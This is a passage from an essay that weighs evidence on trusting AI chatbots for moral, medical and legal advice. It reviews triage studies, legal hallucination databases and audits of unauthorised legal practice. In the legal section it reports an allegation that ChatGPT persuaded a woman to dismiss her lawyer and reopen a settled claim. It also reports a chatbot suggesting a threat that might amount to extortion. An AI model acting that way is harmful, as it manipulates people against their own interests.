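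Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, come closer to measuring deference. They gave people advice on everyday choices between helping themselves and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found the LLM's advice just as persuasive. The LLM's earlier performance didn't affect how persuasive its advice was either. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer if the advice seems good enough. Another possibility is that participants supplied the missing reasons themselves, since it is easy to see why someone might be advised to offer her partner the last slice of pizza.

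### Does seeming wise count as evidence?

People often rate AI moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people evaluated advice on 50 dilemmas and rated GPT-4o's as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

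Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 columns published after their model, GPT-4, was released. People who didn't know which advice came from the AI chose the AI's as more useful 57% of the time. A panel of academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, and the result was compatible with no preference.

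These ratings are evidence of expertise only if people tend to rate right advice above wrong advice. McGrath's difficulty arises again here, because researchers can't easily test this without already knowing which advice is right. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with puzzles, where the right answers were known, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers nearly as often as its right ones. A person's choice to follow an answer therefore raised the odds that it was right by a factor of only about 1.16. The wrong answers in that experiment were unusually tempting, but plausible moral mistakes may also be tempting.

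Style could also explain some of the ratings. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 US adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes that result to GPT-4's writing style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. But their participants judged how useful the advice was, and a reply can be useful because it sets out the considerations well, even if its verdict is wrong.

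Reading the advice may also make people more willing to accept it. Participants in the main experiment preferred a human adviser 72.6% of the time before they saw any advice. A second group read both pieces of advice, labelled by author, and chose the human's 53.2% of the time. But the first group said whom they would rather ask and the second said which advice was more useful, so part of the difference may come from the different questions. If Joan finds the chatbot's reply about her father wise, she has good reason to think about the considerations it raises, but much weaker reason to accept its verdict on trust.

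## Medical advice and whether the system's accuracy reaches the patient

Medicine has far better track records than morality does, so if a good record is ever enough to justify relying on a chatbot, it should be enough here. But the record has to cover the whole process that produces the patient's belief, including the patient's choices about which symptoms to mention and what to take from the reply. Tests that score a model's answers to complete cases leave out both choices.

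### Ten cases and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) tested the whole process. Three doctors wrote ten cases about people at home with a health problem, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. They revised each case until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

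In 2024 the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant played the patient in up to two cases, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 answers.

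The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models, and searched the conversations to see which conditions the chatbots had mentioned.

| How often someone named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

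On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so barely a third of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users', which implies that roughly 45% of the control group's answers named one.

Part of the drop may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if it named any condition on the doctors' list, so answers that listed more conditions had a better chance, and users listed only 1.33 on average.

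The course of action matters more to Joan than the name of her condition, which the hospital can work out. The models were less accurate at choosing a course of action than at naming conditions. Alone, they chose the same course as the doctors 56.3% of the time. People using them did so in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. Random guessing would have scored 20%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

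### Where the right answers went

In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, users began by giving the chatbot only part of the necessary information. They added symptoms later in seven of these conversations, sometimes because the chatbot asked, but never did in the other nine. One user whose case described gallstones left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which gave the chatbot little room to suggest anything else.

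Two participants had a case very like Joan's. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme example of inconsistency, and the first reply was certainly bad, since a terrible headache with a stiff neck is alarming in itself. But only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of a bleed and something a doctor would have asked about.

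*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for what is missing when a patient hasn't yet turned her problem into a complete case. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, cited in the paper, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Patients can therefore supply most of what a diagnosis needs if someone asks them for it.

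Users were also poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Users' final answers were only slightly better, with 38.7% of the conditions they listed being correct, so they would have done nearly as well by choosing from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

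Suppose that all the users' right answers came from their conversations. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69 conversations out of 100, and at most 34 or 35 of those users, about half, repeated one. If a better model had named a relevant condition every time and still only half the users had repeated one, about 50% would have given a right answer, hardly better than the control group. If the models had stayed the same but users had repeated nine relevant suggestions out of ten, 62% would have given a right answer. Better medical knowledge would therefore have helped these users less than clearer communication.

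Even doctors can fail to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on wrong answers. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system than without it, and did worse either way than the system alone.

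### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often report how well their models do on medical licensing questions. Bean and colleagues collected 236 such questions about the conditions in their ten cases, and the models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching case right. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so developers couldn't have used them to predict which cases users would get wrong.

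A more realistic test has a second model play the patient. The researchers gave GPT-4o each case, told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, and let it consult the three chatbots in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants. They were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of chatbot and case, they chose the right course of action in either all ten conversations or none. Their success at naming conditions in a given case was unrelated to how well people did on it.

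The three models are long out of date. Current ones have more medical knowledge, and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms and explaining which possibility matters most. But nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with members of the public and 2026 models. The percentages shouldn't be applied to Joan's chatbot, and a high exam score doesn't show how much those figures have improved.

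### How often does ChatGPT Health miss an emergency?

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, and within weeks it reported about 40 million daily users. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai soon published the first independent safety evaluation. According to Mount Sinai's announcement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), they wrote 60 cases and put each to the system in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and obstacles such as a lack of insurance.

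In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than three physicians had judged necessary. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting. Its suicide alerts were also unreliable in the study.

The exact figure is 51.6%, and it comes from only four cases rather than 60. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that only these four had "emergency department now" as the sole acceptable answer. Each had 16 versions, which makes 64 answers, and 33 of those recommended less urgent care. Two of the cases describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In each pair, one case includes measurements and the other describes only symptoms. The system under-triaged 28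 of the 32 asthma messages and 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis. The overall rate of 52% is therefore a poor estimate for either illness, and a worse one for sudden headaches, which none of the four cases involved.

Some of the answers counted as failures in the asthma case were probably acceptable, too. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the clinician who audited the replication didn't think sending the patient to the emergency department was the only defensible answer.

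Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt resembled an exam. The model had to choose one of four letters, state its confidence and use only the information in the message, and it could not ask clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one version of each of the 60 cases, changing the wording of the message, the form of the answer, or both.

| Message and form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged | All 60 cases: urgency acceptable |
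|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, choice of a letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's own style, choice of a letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

For the same patient-style messages, the rate was 50% when the models wrote freely and 21% when they had to pick a letter. The content of the free answers explains much of the difference. When a patient described symptoms of ketoacidosis without measurements, the models told her to check her glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. Two AI judges, instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, often classified this advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". When the models had to pick a letter, they chose the emergency department in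 all 12 runs of this case.

Changing the format can also have the opposite effect. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, three of five models chose the letter for emergency care in no more than 6 of 25 runs, but recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words.

This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test the product itself. The models also generated a new answer for each format, so some of the advice may have changed as well as the scoring. The main comparison used only one version of each case. When the researchers gave two models all 16 versions of the two symptom-only cases, GPT-5.2 always recommended emergency care. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 of the 16 asthma messages and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis messages, and it varied most when the message included someone playing down the symptoms.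 If Joan's chatbot has the same weakness, she could get the wrong advice by mentioning that her sister thinks it's a migraine.

The free answers also show how much of the decision a chatbot can leave to its user. About 60% of them made more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. "Go to hospital if your neck is stiff" is sensible advice for a patient who will check her neck and go if it is stiff. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study often failed to use good advice already on the screen. Neither triage study included patients, so neither measured how many people would do the checking.

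### Can patients spot a bad answer?

A chatbot's mistakes would matter less if patients could recognise them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), a preprint of a study that NEJM AI published in 2025, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from the public that doctors had answered on a website. Four physicians graded the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They then recruited 300 people for three experiments. Each person judged ten answers, drawn from the doctors' answers and the AI's high- and low-accuracy answers.

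In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In another, participants judged whether answers were valid without knowing the source. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, along with 87% of the inaccurate AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They also rated how likely they would be to follow the advice, giving the accurate AI answers an average of 4.00 out of 5 and the inaccurate ones 3.85. The differences in this rating between the three kinds of answer weren't statistically significant.

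These judgments would hardly help anyone filter out inaccurate answers. If someone saw the AI's accurate and inaccurate answers in their original proportions and kept only those that seemed valid, 58% of the answers they kept would be accurate, compared with 56% of all the answers.

Today's chatbots give far fewer bad answers to questions like these than GPT-3 did, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot. The grading is a more serious problem. An answer could count as low in accuracy because most of the physicians said "maybe", and they knew that an AI had written it. When six other physicians graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "inaccurate" answers may therefore have been acceptable, and the participants may have been less gullible than the results suggest. The participants were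 also imagining themselves as the patient, and someone with a real symptom might read more carefully, or more hopefully.

### When the system asks the questions

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) asks patients for the details it needs, choosing questions based on the diagnoses it is considering and the information still missing. Before suggesting anything, it summarises what it has understood and asks the patient to correct any mistakes. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it with 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment while a physician watched over a video link. The clinician who then saw the patient received the transcript.

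The watching physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they made remarks to patients three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the medical records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and at the top in 55.

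AMIE achieved this result using what real patients typed, and it had to match each patient's own diagnosis, which is a stricter test than naming any plausible condition. This is good evidence that a system can draw out the information that many of Bean and colleagues' participants left out. But AMIE could list up to seven possibilities, whereas the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study mentioned about two. Also, in 52 cases the clinician made the final diagnosis using clinical judgment without a confirming test, and may have read AMIE's suggestions first.

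Other physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE did well with much less information than the clinicians, who could examine the patient, consult her records and read the transcript.

Still, nobody in the study relied on AMIE to decide whether to see a doctor, because everyone already had an appointment. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. It had no comparison group. Zero safety stops in 100 conversations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even if those conversations had been a random sample of all AMIE will ever have. That would be a high rate for a system that millions of people might use without a physician watching.

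Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a more modest use in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. They randomised 5,960 US adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment, but only 1,656 started and the analysis covers 802. Everyone used Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the control group, the model had minimal instructions to answer health questions. In the other groups, it gathered some background, explained what to expect, suggested questions for the doctor and wrote a summary.

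Afterwards, 73.8% of survey respondents who had used the structured versions felt prepared, compared with 57.0% in the control group. Clinicians who reviewed a sample of completed sessions judged 67.2% of the structured sessions comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the control sessions, and found no significant difference in safety. The model had the same medical knowledge in every group, so these improvements came from its instructions. This is an encouraging sign that the failures Bean and colleagues found can be fixed.

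But no group prepared without AI, so the trial can't show that the chatbot works better than a list of questions on paper. Only 59 people had seen a clinician by the time they answered the follow-up survey. Patients' ratings of their experience also didn't correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. If Joan feels well prepared, that is good in itself, but it's poor evidence that the chatbot told her the right things. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded both this trial and the clinic study.

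### The care Joan would otherwise get

How good a chatbot has to be depends partly on what it replaces. At two in the morning, Joan may be choosing between a chatbot, a search engine and her own judgment. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites four studies in which laypeople using their own judgment chose the right level of care only 47% to 62% of the time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that search results can be fragmented and can put frightening but unlikely diseases first. Even so, the people in Bean and colleagues' control group, most of whom searched or went straight to a trusted website, named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did and chose the right care about as often.

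Older symptom checkers, which ask the user a series of questions, are another alternative. The same evaluation of a symptom checker tested one on cases that had been triaged wrongly and reported to the authorities, and it chose the right level of care in 91% of them. Because all the cases were known errors, this result can't show how the tool compares with ordinary triage. Xi (2026), in 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at what care patients intended to seek and what they sought after using an AI symptom checker. The study found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care.

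Joan can't learn much about a general chatbot from either result. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found only four eligible studies. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules, and none involved machine learning. In one, researchers recruited 4,456 users of a Dutch app but could assess its safety for only 126.

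A chatbot that is better than searching could still do harm if people use it instead of something better. Suppose people judge correctly how urgently they need care 80% of the time after calling a nurse, 60% after using a chatbot and 45% after searching. If 100 people switch to the chatbot, 60 from searching and 40 from the nurse, the first group makes 9 more correct decisions and the second makes 8 fewer. That is a net gain of one, which becomes a loss if fewer than about 57 of the 100 would otherwise have searched. People with no nurse to call, or no money for a doctor, benefit most from a moderately good chatbot.

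### When Joan's reliance is warranted

A missed emergency is much worse than a wasted trip, so Joan needs less evidence to follow advice to go to hospital now than advice to wait. Advice to go would be uninformative if a chatbot gave it to everyone, but Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that using a chatbot made people choose more urgent care.

A chatbot's advice to wait deserves the trust of a patient with a sudden headache only if the chatbot has the facts that could change its answer, such as how quickly the headache came on, whether she has a stiff neck or a fever, and whether she has hit her head. If it answers her opening message without asking about these, its accuracy on complete cases doesn't apply to her. She can partly make up for this by asking which symptoms would make her headache an emergency and then checking for them. She also needs to know when to stop waiting,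 in terms she can apply herself, and "if it gets worse" is too vague for someone who is already in pain.

Those precautions make a good answer more likely, but to know how likely, she needs evidence about people like her using a system like hers. Studies so far haven't provided that evidence for current general chatbots used alone at home. So if she can reach a nurse or a doctor, she isn't justified in staying at home with a sudden, severe headache only because the chatbot said she could. Using the chatbot to understand a diagnosis she has already received, or to prepare for an appointment, is much easier to justify, because a clinician will be there to catch some of its mistakes.

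### A trial that would settle it

One of the senior researchers behind Bean and colleagues' study, quoted by the Oxford Internet Institute, compares testing chatbots on real users to the clinical trials required for new drugs. A chatbot trial could recruit people with new symptoms as they look for advice, and randomly assign them to a current chatbot, a version that has to take a medical history first, a nurse helpline, or whatever they would normally use. The main outcome should be what people do. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers to incomplete questions were judged correct, but notes that the study didn't measure how often people were misdiagnosed or treated late.

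It would be wrong to leave someone with a brain bleed at home for the sake of a trial. The researchers could ask each participant to record what she intends to do, then have a clinician review the case immediately and step in if necessary. They would count her recorded decision even if the clinician overruled it. Weeks later, doctors who didn't know which group she had been in would use her medical records to judge how urgently she had needed care. The trial should count unnecessary visits as well as missed emergencies, since a chatbot could avoid missing any emergencies by sending everyone to hospital.

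The trial would have to be large. Suppose people using their normal sources miss 20% of emergencies and researchers want to detect a fall to 10%. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 200 emergencies in each group. If 2% of participants have an emergency, that means 10,000 people per group, or 40,000 across four groups. The developer would probably replace the model before recruitment ended, so the researchers would also need to run a smaller test with human users, like Bean and colleagues', on each new version.

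## Legal advice and whether a layperson can check it

Joan can't check what a chatbot tells her about her headache without seeing a clinician or waiting to find out. Its answer about her eviction deadline looks easier to check because the law that sets the deadline is public and she could read it tonight, though she may be able to confirm less of the answer than she thinks. If she could confirm it, she would avoid Goldman's novice problem because she wouldn't need to judge the chatbot's expertise.

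### One rule, four deadlines

Suppose the chatbot says that a tenant has ten days to respond to a notice like Joan's, so her deadline is 13 March. It links to the statute. She opens the page and finds the ten-day limit.

Joan has now confirmed that she has ten days, but not the date they end. Her landlord posted the notice on Friday 27 February and it reached her on Tuesday 3 March. The chatbot started counting on the day after the notice arrived. If the day of arrival counts as the first day, the deadline is 12 March. If weekends don't count, it is 17 March, and if the ten days run from posting, it is 9 March. The rule for counting days is often in a different text from the rule that sets the number, and Joan won't look for it if she doesn't know it exists.

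| What the answer depends on | How far Joan can check it |
|---|---|
| The number of days | Easily, once she has the right statute |
| Whether the text is current | Usually, if an official site shows amendments |
| The kind of notice she received | Partly, though a faulty notice may have no legal effect |
| How to count the days | Only if she knows to look for the rule |
| What to file, and where | Mostly, by asking the court office |
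| Which defences she loses if she doesn't raise them now | Hardly at all without legal training |

Unlike a patient, Joan has an opponent, and the landlord's lawyer may well take advantage of her mistakes. If she responds on 13 March and there is a respectable argument that the deadline was 9 March, she should expect the lawyer to make it.

She can easily avoid missing the deadline by responding before the earliest of the four dates. She then doesn't have to rely on the chatbot's count of the days, as long as someone has told her that the other dates are possible. But responding early won't help if she writes the wrong thing, such as an admission that could lose her the flat.

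### Facts the chatbot never receives

Like the patients who left out symptoms, people with legal problems often leave out facts that matter. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot study with 16 undergraduates, eight of them law students. The students read the claims and facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The law students conveyed 86.6% of the key facts and the others 68.1%, in messages of similar length.

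The size of this gap is uncertain because each group had eight people. The task also tested memory, which matters less for Joan because she is unlikely to forget her own case. But the law students presumably did better because they could tell which facts were important. Joan could remember everything and still not mention that the notice came by post.

A chatbot could make up for missing facts by asking for them. But when Zhang and colleagues gave three advanced models accounts that left out key facts, the models pointed out the gap in only 4.2% to 7.3% of their responses. They predicted the court's decision anyway in 34.4% to 41.3% of responses.

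In the main experiment, ten models predicted whether courts had upheld, partly upheld or dismissed each claim in 432 cases. Zhang and colleagues scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the court and 0 is no better than chance. Claude Opus 5, the best of the ten, scored 0.43 when it worked from an incomplete account without asking questions, 0.52 when it could first question a simulated client, and 0.65 when it had a complete account. Asking questions therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the incomplete and complete accounts. In a separate comparison of three models, predictions were worse when the models asked questions that failed to bring out the missing facts than when they asked none.

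These scores suggest that Joan shouldn't be reassured just because a chatbot asked her some questions. They don't show how often it would get her deadline wrong, since predicting a Chinese judgment is harder than finding a deadline.

Standard legal tests wouldn't reveal the problem. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that these tests use facts that legal experts have already selected and put in order. A high score may therefore indicate how well a model would serve a lawyer, but not how well it would serve someone like Joan. They also cite an experiment in which retired judges compared claims written by laypeople and by lawyers from the same facts, without knowing who had written which. The judges rated the laypeople's claims lower overall, with exceptions in both directions.

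### Do people notice, and do they check?

Joan would be safer if laypeople could at least sense when legal advice was doubtful. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK. GPT-4o and three specialist lawyers answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each answer.

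| Participants | Source of the advice | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 50 | Disclosed | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 78 (second experiment) | Hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People were significantly more willing to act on GPT-4o's advice than on lawyers' advice when they didn't know the source, but the difference was not significant when they did. In the third experiment, 110 people judged whether a model or a lawyer had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

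Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess the accuracy of any of the advice, so the people who preferred GPT-4o's answers may have preferred the better ones rather than been fooled. The differences were also small, and the lawyers were writing one-paragraph summaries, which they rarely do for clients.

One pair of answers, from GPT-4o and a lawyer, is especially relevant to Joan. A landlord had told a tenant they could keep a dog, but was now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause. GPT-4o replied that the landlord's earlier consent might have changed the agreement, if there was evidence of it. The lawyer added that the lease might require any changes to be in writing, and that the UK Supreme Court had confirmed that such a requirement is binding. The tenant could find out whether the lease had this requirement by reading it, but GPT-4o's answer gave them no reason to look.

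Many people may not check even what they can. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, analysed 153 accounts posted on Reddit by people who had used AI for their own legal problems. In 17.3% of the accounts, the writer reported checking the advice independently. More than half of these writers had compared several chatbots, which may repeat the same mistake. In 19.6% of all the accounts, the writer asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while there was still time to act on their comments.

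These figures are minimums, because people may look up a statute without mentioning it. Reddit users who post about their cases may also not be typical. Asking Reddit users for help has limits too, because most of the replies came from technology forums, where only 11% of replies discussed the substance of the problem, compared with 66% in legal forums. One writer nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant after relying on a court address that the AI had made up, an error that a phone call could have caught.

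### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

The best-known AI error in law is the invented court decision, as in *Mata v. Avianca*. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of rulings in cases where someone submitted material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

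Joan can't work out from this total how often chatbots invent cases, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there have been. The total would be 2.3% of 100,000 filings but only 0.02% of ten million. The number of filings may be large. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in 2026 in two Californian counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). The database also leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, and those that a judge noticed but didn't write about. It depends partly on people sending cases in, and coverage varies by country. In June, 1,116 of its 1,600 cases came from the United States, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

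For the same reason, the split between lawyers and unrepresented people doesn't show which group makes more mistakes. To tell, we would need to know how many people in each group use AI and how closely courts and opponents read their filings. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. The database has 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, and he attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. He may well be right, though the count would also fall if judges stopped remarking on invented cases.

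Joan can catch an invented case quite easily. The Free Law Project, the American nonprofit for which Hicks writes, runs a free tool that shows whether a cited case exists. But to find out whether a real case supports the point, she has to read it carefully. A judgment may set out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it, so Joan could find the sentence the chatbot quoted and not realise that the judge disagreed with it. She usually needs a paid service to find out whether a later court has overturned the decision. And if the chatbot's draft concedes a point unnecessarily, it may take a lawyer who knows her case to notice.

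Suppose a chatbot gives 100 citations, of which five are to invented cases and 15 are to real cases it misdescribes. Checking that each case exists removes the five and raises the share of good citations from 80% to 84%. Now suppose a better model invents none and misdescribes ten. The same check leaves the share at 90%. As models improve, the easiest check for laypeople becomes less useful, and a clean result may give them too much confidence in the citations.

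Searching a real legal database doesn't fully solve this either. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers, and found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support it, so checking that a cited case exists would miss many of these errors. Newer tools are probably more accurate, but Hicks cites recent research in which the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

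### When information becomes advice

Joan can look up the rule, but she mainly wants someone to apply it to her case. In the United States, non-lawyers may give general legal information, but most states let only lawyers apply the law to a particular person's situation. Anyone else who does so may be engaging in the unauthorised practice of law.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, turned 65 court cases on unauthorised practice into conversations with 23 chatbots. The cases concerned immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. A model using rules based on the courts' reasoning classed 58.4% of the 26,910 responses as unauthorised practice, and the rate was higher for newer chatbots.

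This rate includes correct advice as well as bad advice, since both count as unauthorised practice, so it doesn't measure errors. A chatbot that did exactly what Joan needs would score badly. Claude Fable 5's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than that of Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller model. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped an instruction to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice. The change may have made the newer model more useful, more dangerous or both.

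Most responses (81.0%) still suggested consulting a lawyer or a legal aid organisation. Newer chatbots seemed to do this less often, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The fall within conversations was clearer, with the typical chatbot's rate dropping by 12.6 percentage points between the first reply and the second. If Joan keeps asking questions, she may see fewer reminders to get help just as her questions become more specific.

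Escher and colleagues also asked four lawyers to review ten conversations each. The lawyers found some good points, such as lists of places to get help, but many serious faults. Chatbots failed to ask for important facts and accepted the user's idea of what the problem was. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots suggested options including bankruptcy. The reviewer would first have asked about the homeowners' finances and whether a delay would help them. In an injury case, one chatbot recommended threatening to complain to an insurance regulator, which the reviewer thought might amount to extortion.

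The lawyers knew they were reading chatbots' answers and had no human lawyers' answers to compare them with, and some of the models were old. But the lawyers' complaint that chatbots accept the user's question as asked points to a limit on what Joan can check. She asked when her deadline was, and she might confirm the date without learning that the notice was invalid.

### What a lawyer adds

A lawyer owes clients duties of competence, loyalty and confidentiality. If she carelessly gives Joan the wrong date, Joan may be able to sue her for malpractice, and a professional body can discipline her. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and that he was fined and referred to the state bar. These duties don't prevent every error, as the 800 or more cases involving lawyers in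 Charlotin's database show.

People who rely on a non-lawyer generally can't sue for malpractice, because they were never anyone's client. Whether a chatbot's developer is liable in some other way is unsettled. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that the insurer alleges ChatGPT persuaded a woman, its opponent in a disability claim, to dismiss her lawyer and reopen the claim after she had settled it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT can't practise law because it is a tool, not a person. If OpenAI is right, no person vouched for the advice the woman received.

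Legal privilege generally prevents an opponent from finding out what a client and her lawyer said in confidence. Two American rulings from February 2026, neither of which binds other courts, show that people can't count on similar protection when they use a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer and the exchanges weren't confidential. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over material from ChatGPT, but relied on a separate protection for work prepared for a lawsuit.

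Privilege can also make advice more accurate. Suppose Joan rents her spare room to a friend, which her lease forbids. A lawyer needs to know this, and Joan can safely tell her. If Joan asks a chatbot instead and leaves this out, the advice won't take it into account, but if she includes it, her landlord's lawyer might one day read it. One of Escher and colleagues' reviewers objected because of this risk when a chatbot asked an immigrant about overstayed visas and past arrests.

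### When there is no lawyer to ask

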